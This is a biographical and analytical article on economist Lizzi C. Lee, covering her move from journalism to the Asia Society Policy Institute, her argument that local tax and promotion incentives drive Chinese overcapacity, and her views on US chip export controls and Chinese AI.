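# Lizzi C. Lee: from economics journalism to the Asia Society Policy Institute

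## How did Lizzi C. Lee move from an economics doctorate to journalism and then to a think tank?

Lizzi C. Lee is an economist and former broadcast journalist who works on the Chinese economy as a fellow at the Center for China Analysis, part of the Asia Society Policy Institute in the United States. She leads the Center's Economics and Technology Pillar, one of five research areas, and co-leads two initiatives there: "The Art of Dealing with China", on the China strategies of multinational companies, and "The Business of Being Well", on China's health economy. She held these roles in September 2026, according to the biography accompanying *Rewiring Incentives* (2026), a US-China Business Council interview with her about excess industrial capacity.

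The Asia Society is a New York nonprofit that works on relations between Asia and the West, and the Policy Institute is its think tank. Kevin Rudd, a former prime minister of Australia, became the institute's founding head in 2015 and later set up the Center within it to produce policy research on China, with an emphasis on Chinese-language sources. Asia Society (2022) scheduled the Center's public launch for 3 October 2022, so the Center was very new when Lee was first linked with it.

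### Education and Wall St TV

Lee holds a BA in economics and mathematics from Wellesley College and a doctorate in economics from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Her biographies give no year for either degree and no thesis title.

After MIT, those biographies place Lee at Wall St TV (今日華爾街, roughly "Wall Street Today"), an independent Chinese-language outlet in New York. *Lizzi C. Lee*, an early author page at The Diplomat, describes her as a Wall St TV broadcast journalist covering politics and economics, and how they intersect, in China and elsewhere. Kaiser Kuo, host of the Sinica Podcast, a long-running English-language programme on China, told his listeners in January 2025 that she had "turned away from the world of finance" and reinvented herself as a journalist. Her biographies mention no job in finance, so he may have meant only the career that an MIT economist could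 have expected. Lee did not respond to the remark, and her reasons for the change remain private.

Her early writing in English went well beyond economics. Between July 2021 and May 2022 she published six articles in The Diplomat, a magazine on Asian affairs. She first profiled Qin Gang, China's new ambassador to the United States, who had little experience of the country but had direct access to Xi Jinping. Six days later she wrote about the crackdown on private education technology companies, which she attributed to long-standing public anger over unequal schooling and the pressure on families to keep up. Later in August she covered the Canadian extradition hearings of Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the telecoms company Huawei. In September she wrote about *Red Roulette*, Desmond Shum's memoir of corruption among China's rich, and found in it signs of the political and economic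 shifts that came before Xi's second term.

The last two articles are even further from her training. In November 2021 she wrote about the tennis player Peng Shuai's accusation of sexual assault and argued that tennis in China can be used for political ends, which leaves athletes open to exploitation. In May 2022 she reported on Gao Yusheng, a retired Chinese ambassador who had spoken openly about how badly the war in Ukraine was going for Russia, and whose comments soon disappeared. Only the education article is directly about economic policy, and even there her explanation is social. Three of the six headlines are basic questions a reader might ask (who is this man, why did this happen, what comes next), which fits her work of explaining Chinese news events to people who had first heard of them that week.

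### The China Project

By the summer of 2022, Lee was also interviewing in English for The China Project, a US-based news company founded in 2016 as SupChina. A July roundup of the company's new video series listed her as the host of "ChinaEDGE Live", where she talked to people who understood Chinese business and money (The China Project, 2022). By March 2023 she was hosting "The Signal Live with Lizzi Lee", which covered business and technology.

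Her conversation with Jacob Dreyer, a writer and editor in Shanghai, shows how she interviews. In The China Project's *The most underreported story about China*, she asks him only four questions, and he answers each at length. She first invites him to explain how he came to spend over a decade in Shanghai. She then turns to his New York Times op-ed, which maintained that many Chinese scholars deeply respect American values, and asks how serious scholars, not the nationalists who dominate online argument, actually see the United States. Dreyer answers that many of these scholars spent five to seven years on American doctorates, so the country is part of their own past, and its recent troubles have left them confused.

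Her third and sharpest question is which trend will prevail if young Chinese are becoming better educated and more cosmopolitan while their government grows more hostile to the West. Dreyer does not accept the premise. He replies that education doesn't guarantee that a person will like what the US government does, and that much depends on what young Chinese see when they look at America. Finally, she asks which story the English-language press most neglects. He picks the structure of the economy, including whether China wants to be the world's factory or its marketplace, and who would pay for a reform such as a property tax in a country where, by his figure, real estate makes up two-thirds of household wealth. Lee had read the op-ed closely and asks about the points that were open to question, but she offers no opinion of her own.

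The China Project announced on Monday 6 November 2023 that it would close. In *Some sad news*, its managers wrote that people in both China and the United States had repeatedly accused the company of secretly serving the other country's government. They said that defending itself had led to high legal fees and, worse, had scared off investors, advertisers and sponsors. Subscriptions were growing but did not yet cover its costs, and a source of funding it had been counting on fell through that week. Wang, Han and Patrick, in *US media outlet The China Project to close over lack of funds*, also described it as a target of both American "China hawks" and a nationalistic Chinese tabloid.

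That is mostly the company's own account, though its managers emphasized slightly different causes. BusinessLIVE (2023) reported the next day that the chief executive, Bob Guterma, insisted there was no problem with the business model and said investor interest had dropped steeply over the previous six months. But a company that still needs new investment after more than seven years is vulnerable to such a drop, whatever the cause. The timing was also bad, because the managers had held their most successful conference the week before and had just launched a database product that they expected to bring in much more revenue.

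### Posts at the Center for China Analysis

Lee was affiliated with the Center before the closure. ChinaFile's *Lizzi C. Lee* (2023), a contributor page in an online magazine on China, lists her as an honorary junior fellow of the Center's Chinese economy programme on 1 March 2023. She was not on Asia Society's September 2022 staff list, which suggests that she joined between those dates, although an honorary fellow might not have counted as staff.

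She still held that title on 27 September 2023, when she moderated Asia Society's *AI's Impact on the Chinese Economy*, one of three webinars on Chinese AI that she led that year. By 29 November, the date of Asia Society's *Deciphering the U.S.-China AI Showdown* (2023), she had become an affiliated researcher. The China Project, her other platform, closed between those dates. The closure may not explain her move, since she had been working with the Center for at least eight months by then and neither organisation publicly linked the two events.

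Biographies can mislead about the dates of a career because people are slow to update them. Three weeks after The China Project announced that it was closing, Asia Society was still introducing Lee as the current host of "The Signal". A title in a biography is therefore good evidence that she had taken the post by the time the biography was published, but not of when she took it or how long she kept it.

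The start date of her fellowship is also uncertain, because Asia Society does not seem to have announced it. It introduced her as a fellow when it ran an extract from Lee (2024), *China Sets the Stage for the Third Plenum by Unveiling Financial Reforms*, an op-ed about a financial forum held in Shanghai on 19 and 20 June 2024. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (NCUSCR, 2024) also called her a fellow for an event on 22 July. She was therefore promoted between the end of November 2023 and the summer of 2024. By September 2026 she was in charge of the Economics and Technology Pillar, a role that also has no published starting date.

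Lee kept broadcasting after she became a fellow. At the July 2024 event, she was still the host of Wall St TV and was again the interviewer. She questioned Scott Kennedy, a specialist on Chinese industrial policy at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, about the Communist Party's Third Plenum, the meeting at which the leadership usually sets out its economic course for the following years. She was thus both a journalist and a think-tank researcher for well over a year. Her 2026 biography no longer mentions Wall St TV.

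Her subjects changed more visibly, from ambassadors and tennis players to China's economy. After the piece on Gao Yusheng, nearly two years passed before she wrote for The Diplomat again. A later version of The Diplomat's *Lizzi C. Lee* lists three new articles within three weeks in April and May 2024. One covered overcapacity (more production capacity than buyers will absorb at prices that cover costs) and the trade dispute over it between China and the United States. The others covered the new head of China's stock market regulator and the property market.

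### Her own view of the change

Lee talked about the difference between her two occupations in the January 2025 Sinica interview. Kuo asked about her op-ed in Nikkei, in which she had argued that counting the China hawks in Donald Trump's incoming administration was pointless because U.S.-China relations would depend on which country managed to adapt and reform itself. He asked whether that was Beijing's view or her own.

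Lee joked that after all that flattery, Kuo was now calling her a dilettante, someone who writes about many things with no clear focus, "but that's precisely what I am". Kuo disagreed. She then answered seriously that journalists put questions to experts, but as a policy researcher she has to ask herself the same questions. She found that she was "interrogating" herself much more than before.

A reporter can pass on what Beijing thinks and stop there, but a think tank fellow has to say whether Beijing is right. Kuo's question had raised this difference. Lee eventually said that her argument was both the view of people she had talked to in China and the result of her own reflection.

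She used Trump's first term to show how her judgement had shifted. Journalists, who tend to focus on immediate news such as who gets which post, had focused then on how many soybeans China would promise to buy. The number had seemed vital, but neither she nor Kuo could now remember it. She now thought the real turning point had been the American measures against two Chinese telecoms companies, ZTE and then Huawei. In her view, these convinced Beijing that Washington was prepared to shut down a Chinese firm, and set off China's drive for technological self-reliance.

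Later in the interview, Lee had to apply the test to an old argument of her own and correct it, which interviewers seldom have to do because the claims are their guests'. At The China Project, she and her colleagues had discussed Xi's economic programme as a "Red New Deal", and Lee had suggested that the fast recovery of 2020 persuaded the leadership to accept short-term pain for long-term gain. When Kuo asked how well the idea had held up, she said she still thought the reasoning broadly valid, but that she had not given enough thought to what "short term" and "long term" meant, or to how an economy gets from one to the other. The 2020 rebound had been nearly automatic, but when a recovery takes more than five years, some of the damage done along the way may never be repaired.

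In her new role, Lee has not taken a firm position on every question. Asked about Beijing's approach to Europe and the war in Ukraine, she said that she was not the best-informed person on the subject and was still putting her thoughts in order. She called herself "a little ambiguous" on whether China needed a more aggressive stimulus, but she was sure that the government had to signal its intentions to markets and citizens far more clearly.

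She returned to the limits of journalism when Kuo asked her to recommend a younger analyst. She chose Barclay Bram, an anthropologist who studies young people in China and has also worked with the Center. Crediting Bram with the observation, she said that reporters arrive with questions and sometimes with the answers already in mind, while he lets the questions come out of the conversation. At the time, she and Bram were hosting "China Remix", a video series on Chinese youth.

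### Media work

Kuo introduced her in that episode as "just about the best-informed analyst looking at the big important issues", though he is a friend and former colleague, so the compliment may be partial. She had been on the programme several times before. Sinica Podcast's *Revisiting the Red New Deal*, the second part of a conversation with Lee and the China scholar Jude Blanchette, describes her as "an economist turned China analyst". The Wire China's *Lizzi C. Lee* mentions her fellowship but still uses the older label, "economist turned journalist".

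She is now a guest on programmes more often than a host. On 11 December 2025 she appeared for 52 minutes on the Driving with Dunne episode *Why It's So Hard to Fix China's Overcapacity and Brutal Price Wars* (2025), after writing a Foreign Affairs article on the same problem. She also contributed eight times to ChinaFile's written round tables, called "Conversation", between March 2023 and September 2026. Most of her contributions are about China's economy or its relations with Washington, including two on the Xi–Trump summit of September 2026, and one from 2026 is about AI governance.

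The outlets she publishes in have changed too. In mid-2024 her biography listed The Diplomat, The China Project, World Politics Review and Russia Matters, a site at Harvard's Belfer Center. Two years later it lists Foreign Affairs, the Financial Times, Nature, Foreign Policy and Harvard Business Review, along with commentary for Bloomberg, CNN, NPR, the BBC and The Wall Street Journal. DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, carries almost the same biography word for word, so the two are effectively one source. Neither includes a count to support the claim that she has published "extensively" in those journals.

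## What has she written about how China's economy works?

Since 2024 Lee has written mainly about why Chinese factories make more than they can sell at a profit, and why Beijing struggles to stop them. Her answer, which she took about eighteen months to reach in print, is that local governments benefit from production even when producers lose money.

### The first version, in 2024

Lee's first article on the subject was *Beyond Tariffs*, published in The Diplomat in 2024 after Janet Yellen, then US Treasury secretary, visited China that April. Yellen had warned of a "China Shock 2.0", a second flood of cheap Chinese goods, this time high-tech ones. Most of the article sets out the two governments' positions. The US government suspected China of a deliberate strategy to dominate the industries of the future. The Chinese government regarded periods of overcapacity as a normal part of moving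 into more advanced manufacturing, and thought the Western complaint partly hypocritical.

Lee explains the problem in one paragraph, crediting Chinese economists. They blamed China's very high national savings, 45% of GDP, which a state-dominated banking system lends disproportionately to traditional industries. That may explain why China makes too much steel, but the article opens with electric vehicles, a new industry that had attracted too much money. Lee proposed joint US–China innovation in non-sensitive sectors, Chinese investment in American factories, and American versions of China's special economic zones, which offer companies tax breaks and simpler procedures. These measures might have calmed the trade dispute, but Chinese cities would still have had the same reasons to overbuild.

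The following month, she came closer to her later argument in an article on the property market. According to its summary on her author page at The Diplomat, a true recovery depends on "deep fiscal and tax reforms".

### Why local governments overbuild

Her fullest account is "The China Model's Fatal Flaw", an essay that Foreign Affairs published shortly before she appeared on Driving with Dunne. It was available by 24 October 2025, when a forum user posted long extracts.

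Lee places the main problem behind China's surplus on the supply side. The usual explanation is that the state subsidizes investment heavily while households consume an unusually small share of GDP, so factories have to export what people at home don't buy. In 2024 she described overcapacity as part of Beijing's strategy, but the essay describes a "seemingly uncontrollable" surge that the leadership is struggling to contain. Central authorities began warning against "blind expansion" in solar power, batteries and electric vehicles in mid-2024. A year later, a price war in the solar industry still cut prices by about 40%, and senior officials were meeting companies to urge restraint.

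Her explanation starts with the careers of local officials. The Communist Party judges them mainly on growth, jobs and tax revenue, and a new factory brings all three. The tax system adds a second incentive. Value-added tax (VAT), China's largest tax, is charged on the difference between a company's sales and its purchases from suppliers. The central government takes half, and the local government where the good is produced, rather than consumed, gets the other half.

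This incentive can be strong. China's standard VAT rate on manufactured goods is 13%, and half the revenue stays local. Suppose a battery plant buys 600 million yuan of materials from other provinces and sells its batteries for 1 billion. It owes 52 million in tax on the 400 million difference, and the local half is 26 million. If the city can persuade the whole chain of suppliers to move there too, the tax rises to 130 million and the local half to 65 million, while the cities where people buy the batteries get none of it.

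The plant owes VAT even if it loses money, because a company can't deduct wages or interest when it calculates the tax. If those cost the plant 450 million yuan a year, it loses 50 million and still owes the full 52 million. These figures exclude export refunds and credits for new equipment, which both reduce what a city collects. A price war eventually hurts the city too, because if battery prices fall by 40% and materials cost the same, there is no value added left to tax. But no city can prevent that by building less on its own, since its neighbours would keep building.

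Lee doesn't think the system is simply wasteful. Her main example is Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, which over a decade put about $25 billion of state capital into struggling companies, including the electric car maker Nio and the display manufacturer BOE. By her figures, this drew in about $96 billion of further investment and produced around $9 billion in tax revenue. Tax alone has returned little more than a third of the outlay, so the case for the model also rests on jobs and the value of the city's shareholdings. Other provinces saw Hefei's success and raced to build their own clusters, but this kind of investment is much less likely to pay off when many cities make it at once than when one city makes it early.

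Normally some of these companies would then go bankrupt. In Lee's account, state-backed banks prefer to roll over their loans, because a company that keeps paying interest looks solvent and the bank can avoid recording a loss. Local officials also don't want a large employer to collapse. The industry is therefore left with more capacity than demand justifies, and the surviving firms compete by cutting prices. The Chinese word for this exhausting competition is *neijuan*, or involution.

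Lee argues that the property crash and the crackdown on private business and investment since 2020 have made the problem worse. Private companies outside the favoured industries had always found bank loans hard to get, and many raised money from venture capital or on foreign stock exchanges instead. By October 2020, 217 Chinese companies with a combined value of $2.2 trillion had listed on major US exchanges. When these sources of money shrank, entrepreneurs probably had more reason to go into whatever their local government was funding.

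Beijing's difficulty is partly that private companies are now the worst offenders, whereas state-owned companies caused earlier gluts. Forced mergers and closures would eliminate jobs and could stall local economies that rely on these industries. They would also reduce exports, one of the few parts of the economy still doing well. Lee calls the price wars a "mere symptom" and wants Beijing to change how it rewards local officials. It now promotes them largely for the growth they deliver, and factory floor space and new roads count towards that growth even if nobody needs them.

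Some outside evidence supports the later steps of this argument. *Growth without profits* (2026), a working paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, finds that markups (the gap between price and cost) have been falling at listed Chinese companies. Even the less productive firms are cutting prices, as one would expect if weak competitors stay in the market. But the paper also finds that productivity within firms has risen since 2020, while Lee's essay emphasizes credit going to companies whose productivity is declining. Both could be true, since listed companies are probably stronger than average. Neither finding tests her claim that VAT and promotions are the root cause, which would require comparing places or periods with different tax rules.

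### When is excess capacity harmful?

Lee dislikes the word "overcapacity", although it appears in the essay's subtitle, "Why Beijing Can't Overcome Overcapacity". She called it "poorly defined" in January 2025, before the essay came out, and discussed it again soon after publication on the Sinica Podcast episode *Lizzi Lee on Involution, Overcapacity, and China's Economic Model*. The episode's outline lists a segment on what got lost in the Foreign Affairs editing process, followed by one on why the term is "misleading and morally loaded". The outline doesn't say what she thought was lost; an objection to the word seems likely, but that is a guess.

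She explained her objection most clearly to the US-China Business Council in September 2026, when she called overcapacity a "useful shorthand but a sloppy term". Producing more than the home market needs is not harmful in itself, she said, since Germany, Japan and South Korea all built their industries around exports. Cheap Chinese solar panels and batteries have also made the move to clean energy far less expensive. Lower prices attract new buyers, so demand can partly catch up with capacity that looked excessive.

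Lee's test has two parts. Capacity is excessive if it exceeds what the whole world, not just China, can reasonably be expected to absorb in the near future. It is also harmful if selling at a loss becomes a lasting practice across the industry. She considers the problem more serious when those losses spill into international markets, and worse still when local governments block bankruptcies to protect jobs.

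Polysilicon, the raw material for most solar panels, fails both parts. According to *What's New about Involution?* (Pettis, 2025), Chinese capacity had reached roughly twice global demand, and the industry was using less than 40% of it in 2025. Many producers were selling solar panels for less than their variable costs, so each additional panel added to their losses, but local governments kept supporting them.

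Other industries are harder to judge because the test depends on how long the "near future" is. A battery plant that looks excessive over two years may look sensible over ten, particularly if its low prices create the demand. Local officials could use that argument to defend almost any project. The Council also asked Lee how China could avoid repeating the cycle in robotics, where the "near future" is especially hard to define because nobody yet knows how large the market will be.

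### Her disagreement with Michael Pettis

Michael Pettis, an economist at Carnegie China, instead traces the same price wars to the end of the property bubble in 2021–22. Investment had driven an unusually large share of China's growth for decades, so the collapse in building threatened the growth rate. Beijing made up for it by moving investment into manufacturing, whether or not anyone would buy the extra goods. The money went disproportionately to industries the government had named as strategic, above all solar panels, electric vehicles and batteries, which is why involution was worst there.

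Pettis therefore thinks involution is a new name for an old problem. In the summer of 2025, polysilicon producers were discussing a 50 billion yuan fund to buy up and close about a third of their capacity, and prices rose by nearly 70% in July. He expected the plan to help the polysilicon industry but not the country. If investment falls in one sector, it has to rise in another or growth slows, and part of the petrochemical industry was already planning to expand by almost half by 2028. He thinks the only real solutions are to transfer income to households so they can buy more, or to close factories and accept slower growth.

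Pettis and Lee agree that telling companies to stop cutting prices won't work, but they disagree about what would. If Beijing followed Lee's advice and stopped rewarding officials for building factories, Pettis would expect investment and growth to fall unless households spent more. If it followed Pettis's advice and gave households more money, Lee's account implies that officials would still want their own battery plants because they would still earn tax from production. The two accounts are easier to combine than either suggests, because Lee's explains why so many cities build the same thing and Pettis's explains why the country as a whole invests so much.

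More fundamentally, Lee measures capacity against global demand, while Pettis compares it mainly with demand at home and treats a large trade surplus as a way of making other countries share the burden. A profitable Chinese car exporter is no problem by Lee's standard, but it may still be part of one by Pettis's if Chinese households earn too little to buy a matching amount from abroad. Lee's comparison with Germany and South Korea is also weaker than it looks, because China is so much larger that the rest of the world has more trouble absorbing its surplus.

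Lee's colleague Diana Choyleva is closer to Pettis. In the Asia Society Policy Institute's *China 2026 What to Watch* (2025), a collection of forecasts from the Center, she estimates that real rebalancing would mean raising household income from 61% of GDP to nearly 70%. Beijing would have to accept annual growth of 2–3% in the meantime. That would be much harder politically than Lee's proposal to change the criteria for promoting mayors, although her reform would also threaten many local budgets.

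### Tariffs, stimulus and capital markets

Lee doesn't expect foreign pressure to solve the problem. In 2024 she wrote that tariffs might not be enough, and in her January 2025 interview with Kuo she said that tariffs were not much of a problem in themselves for China, which had spent years rerouting its trade and investing in Southeast Asia. She was more worried about timing. China was exporting at record levels because demand at home was weak, so its economy had little room to absorb an abrupt shock from Donald Trump's new administration.

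She was equally doubtful about *daobi gaige*, a theory popular with some reformers that outside pressure can force China to change direction or can strengthen liberal factions in the party. She called it "too far-fetched". In her view, pressure can speed up changes that Beijing already wants. Her example was the reform of China's capital markets, which the leadership had discussed for more than a decade but never treated with such urgency.

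She said part of the motive was security. If foreign investors own more Chinese assets, cutting economic ties becomes expensive for them too. Hong Kong could also attract money from the Middle East and Southeast Asia by managing wealth for the region. Both benefits depend on investors coming first, and by December 2025 Lee was writing that global capital had retreated. Better stock markets would also help with overcapacity, since they would give private companies a source of money that doesn't depend on which industries a local government favours.

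Kuo also asked Lee for the best arguments against a large stimulus. She first said that many of the people who most need cash, such as migrant workers and villagers, don't have bank accounts. This is a weak argument against a stimulus, because the government could look for another way to pay them. Her stronger argument was that Chinese households tend to save extra money, and their savings had been going into government bonds rather than shops or shares. She said Chinese policymakers accepted that demand was weak but preferred to treat the causes, for example by providing affordable housing and buying unsold homes so that developers could pay their debts. She expected the property adjustment to take three to five years.

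Lee took the harm from waiting seriously. Kuo suggested that falling prices might mean Chinese consumers were getting better goods for less, and Lee agreed that this was partly true. But low prices also reduce company profits, which leads to less investment and fewer jobs, so a person who benefits from a cheap car may work for a supplier that can no longer afford to hire.

### Private companies and the state

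In her chapter in *China 2026*, Lee asks whether China can combine a lively private sector with state-directed innovation. She compares entrepreneurs to the goose that lays golden eggs, and says Xi Jinping wants to tether the goose, not kill it. Beijing needs private companies to compete with the United States in technology, but trusts them less as they become more important. It also wants them to rely on domestic suppliers, although advanced research depends on foreign partners, data and capital. Lee thinks the Chinese system is, for now, much better at scaling up existing technologies than at inventing new ones.

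Local governments are again a large part of the problem. Xi may tell entrepreneurs they are partners in national development, but a local authority that has run out of money can open an investigation into a company, even one based in another province. This practice is known as "long-arm fishing". The need for revenue, which leads officials to keep bad companies alive in the Foreign Affairs essay, leads them to prey on good ones in this chapter. In 2025 China passed its first comprehensive law to promote the private economy, and Lee thinks its value will depend on whether courts and officials enforce it.

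She describes three possible futures. The most likely is a "managed hybrid", in which robotics, electric vehicles and other favoured fields do well while entrepreneurs elsewhere remain cautious. A "China Renaissance" would require serious legal reform and bring investment back to ordinary services and shops as well as technology. The least likely is "Japanification with Soviet Characteristics", a long stagnation made worse by political control and isolation. Lee lists useful signs to watch for, including new company formation, stock market listings and the use of exit bans against businesspeople. But she attaches no numbers to them, and the managed hybrid would fit almost any year in which some industries boom and others don't.

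In a Harvard Business Review article published on 10 June 2026, Lee and her co-authors advise foreign companies to stop treating China only as a market or a rival, and to develop new technology there for use around the world. They cite China's quick regulatory approval, its large supply of engineers, and its clusters where researchers, suppliers and factories work side by side. The website of the Global Times, a state-run Chinese newspaper, published a shortened translation as *美媒:跨国公司借助中国经验加快学习* (2026), roughly "US media: multinationals use Chinese experience to learn faster".

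Hefei's imitators were trying to build clusters of this kind. The article describes the intense competition in them as an advantage because it tests a product before the company sells it elsewhere. A multinational can take what it has learned to a market with better margins, but many Chinese suppliers in the same cluster have to depend on local prices.

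## How did she come to write about China's AI industry, and what does she argue?

Lee first worked on AI at the Center in 2023, as a moderator questioning specialists. About seventeen months later, she made her main argument in an article on the Chinese company DeepSeek. She argued that US export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, risk speeding up the innovation that Washington wants to slow.

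### The 2023 webinars

The three webinars were about generative AI, which produces text or images on request. The first, on 24 August, covered the technology, the leading Chinese companies and the rules they work under. Lee's guests included the journalist Karen Hao and the investor Jenny Xiao. The second, on 27 September, covered the economy. Its speakers included Caiwei Chen, a reporter who had also written for The China Project, and Nigel Inkster, who had spent 31 years in the British Secret Intelligence Service. In the third, on 29 November, Lee discussed competition between the United States and China, particularly in defence, with Paul Scharre and Paul Triolo.

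Asia Society's *Implications of China's AI Strategy* combines the panelists' views and rarely makes clear who held which. Some thought AI could tilt China's economy further from consumption towards investment. If machines replace workers, households have less to spend while factories can produce more. They expected overproduction in various sectors, followed by price wars and trade disputes with richer countries. These predictions came from Lee's guests in 2023, and she wrote about the same problems two years later.

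The panelists also concluded that American chip sanctions had sped up China's move towards its own AI industry. They thought open-source research was helping Chinese companies catch up, despite the added burden of censorship. The people Lee was interviewing were therefore familiar with the central idea of her DeepSeek article at least fourteen months before she published it. She may have reached it independently, since she traces China's drive for self-reliance to the American measures against ZTE and Huawei, which came years before generative AI.

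### From Huawei to DeepSeek

In her January 2025 interview with Kuo, Lee described those measures as the real turning point, but she didn't claim that China would soon catch up in chips. She said the officials and strategists she talked to were much more cautious than China's nationalist media. Business people were cautious too, which she hadn't expected.

She illustrated this with a story from Mei Yonghong, a former official at China's science ministry. In the 2000s, when the ministry was choosing projects for a major national technology programme, someone proposed new energy vehicles. The officials rejected the idea immediately. They thought China's car industry could at most assemble kits of imported parts, and for a decade state-owned carmakers did little else. China later became very good at making electric cars, which nobody in the room had predicted. Lee said she thought of this story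 when people discussed whether China could produce its own Nvidia, the American company that designs the leading AI chips.

The story is a good warning against confident forecasts, but chips may be a harder case than cars. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands have all tightened their rules on selling chipmaking technology to China, according to *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies. The Dutch company ASML has restricted sales of its most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. China's electric car makers never had to manage without foreign equipment on that scale.

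Days after the interview, DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the leading American ones while reportedly using far less computing power. Lee responded on 26 January with *DeepSeek and the Strategic Limits of U.S. Sanctions*, the day before Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 18%. She begins with the official purpose of the controls, to keep China from getting the hardware behind advances in AI in order to protect national security and preserve America's technological lead. She then presents DeepSeek's models as a reason to question whether the controls work. The article is behind The Wire China's paywall, but the line under the headline gives its thesis, that the controls "risk accelerating Chinese innovation".

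That is a fairly modest claim, since a policy can carry this risk and still be worth having. Lee could make it without holding the stronger view that the controls have failed or that Washington should drop them. An editor, rather than Lee, may have written the line.

### Her work on AI since 2025

Three days after the article appeared, Lee moderated the first webinar in a new series, "China's DeepSeek Moment". The Center for China Analysis (2025) brought back three guests from 2023: Triolo, Xiao and the researcher Qiheng Chen. On 4 February, within ten days of the article's publication, she led a similar discussion for NCUSCR (2025) with Kevin Xu, a technology investor, and Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser at the RAND research institute who had worked for the American semiconductor industry's trade association.

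The series soon covered more than DeepSeek. In the August episode *China's Tech Front* (Center for China Analysis, 2025), Lee and her guests discussed Chinese chip startups, robots and brain-computer interfaces, and tried to guess where the next breakthrough like DeepSeek's would come from. In March 2026 she asked Triolo and Alvin Wang Graylin, another honorary senior fellow, to take stock of the year since R1. The Center for China Analysis (2026) framed the question as whether the gap with the United States was "narrowing, shifting, or fundamentally misunderstood". As in 2023, Lee mainly drew out other people's answers.

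She also discussed AI and work when she returned to the Sinica Podcast in late 2025. The episode's outline contrasts "labor-augmenting" technology, which helps a worker produce more, with "labor-replacing" technology, which does the work instead. The segment lasted less than three minutes, and the outline lists the subject but not her opinion.

The distinction matters for China's weak household spending because a tool that makes workers more productive can raise their pay, whereas one that replaces them may cut it. Farquharson (2026) reports in *China's AI Jobs Problem* that Chinese economists have since voiced this fear. On 23 October 2026, China's State Council told local governments to be careful about how quickly they introduce AI in industries that employ many people, though Beijing still strongly favours spreading the technology.

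Lee's most recent known piece on AI is a 2026 Substack post, "When the Constraint Becomes the Strategy". The Center recommended it as a broader view of the themes in a report on that July's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The title suggests that she had moved on from whether controls might provoke innovation to how Chinese companies had built their plans around a shortage of chips, and that she accepts the shortage is real. The title alone doesn't show how she weighs the benefits of adapting against the drawbacks.

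Other people wrote *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), which discusses AI safety at length. Lee has no well-known position on that subject, although she contributed to a ChinaFile round table on AI governance that year. Graylin found that leading Chinese labs generally treated safety as a matter of obeying the rules. Several people told him that American chip limits made this worse, because a lab short of computing power is more likely to skimp on testing. They had an obvious interest in saying so, and a lab with more chips might use them to train a bigger model rather than test more. Triolo was more impressed by the growing number of Chinese institutions that test advanced models, but he noted that the strongest of them, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also builds models and has no clear legal power to inspect those of other companies.

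### How could a chip shortage help Chinese AI?

The case for Lee's thesis starts with efficiency. A lab with unlimited chips can improve a model by making it larger, but a lab with a fixed supply has to get more out of each chip. One common method is a "mixture of experts", in which only some parts of the model process each piece of text. If a new method halves the computation needed, the lab can train on twice as much text with the same hardware.

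A chip shortage may well direct Chinese researchers towards efficiency, but that alone won't close the gap, because efficiency multiplies the computing power a lab already has. Suppose an American lab has six times as many chips as a Chinese one. If both adopt the new method, both can do twice as much, and the American lab can still do six times as much as the Chinese one. The Chinese lab narrows the gap only if its rival is slow to copy the idea, and DeepSeek makes copying easier by publishing so much of its work.

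The second part of the case concerns Chinese chips. When Washington stops Nvidia from selling its best products in China, it protects Chinese chipmakers much as a tariff or an import ban would. Companies that would have preferred Nvidia have to buy from Huawei and help fix its software. Huawei keeps the money and experience even if the United States later relaxes the rules.

There is some evidence of this. At the Shanghai conference, Huawei showed the Atlas 950 SuperPoD. To make up for weaker chips, it links up to 8,192 of them so that they behave like one very large computer. Meituan, a food delivery company, has gone further and released the first trillion-parameter model trained entirely on Chinese chips, according to *Around the Horn (26th episode)* from ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI. Meituan used a cluster of 50,000 chips.

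Others have taken the argument beyond the risk that Lee described. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that dependence on scarce resources drives China's AI effort, so tighter controls strengthen the system they are supposed to weaken. This claim is hard to test, because almost any Chinese advance under tighter controls would seem to confirm it.

Many Chinese companies also release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises the US Congress, contrasts American labs' heavy spending on computing power with China's emphasis on open development and rapid use across the economy. The commission attributes China's approach partly to chip controls and partly to state backing.

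The approach has won users. Fortune (2026) reported that by April 2026 Chinese models had overtaken American ones on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many models. China was also processing 140 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) a day, 1,400 times as many as at the start of 2024. This doesn't mean Chinese models are better, since a developer may choose one because it is cheap. Serving so many users takes many chips, and Graylin thinks Huawei's giant clusters are much more useful for training than for cutting the cost of each answer.

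Business may explain the Chinese labs' openness more than chips do. Chinese customers pay little for text models, so the labs increasingly rely on sales abroad, where free downloads help publicize them. Lab leaders told Graylin that the government had not pressed them to stop releasing their models. But Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Beijing was considering limits on exports of the country's most advanced models. These limits would restrict the part of China's AI industry that has done best overseas.

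### What does the shortage cost?

Executives at Chinese AI companies said publicly in January 2026 that limited access to chips was holding them back. Graylin and colleagues found much the same in Shanghai six months later. Engineers there said Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones, and one rated them below Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. Adapting a model to run on Chinese chips also takes engineering time that an American lab can spend improving its model.

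The most advanced Chinese models still depend largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies use through partners abroad. Triolo reports an allegation that Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, got access to the chips in Southeast Asia. He expects Moonshot to keep its most important training on Nvidia hardware if it can, because Nvidia's software is more mature and researchers work faster with it. ChinAI also rejects as misinformation reports that DeepSeek and Zhipu, another leading lab, trained their latest models entirely on Chinese chips.

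A successful Chinese model is weaker evidence that controls backfire if the company trained it on rented Nvidia chips, because its success may mainly show that the controls had a gap. Meituan's model is better evidence for Lee's thesis because its developers relied on Chinese hardware. But Meituan might have built a stronger model sooner with Nvidia's chips, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls.

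By late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the strongest American ones. Critics of the controls can argue that several years of restrictions have produced only a short lead. Supporters can reply that the lead would have been shorter, or might have disappeared, if Chinese labs had been free to buy whatever they wanted.

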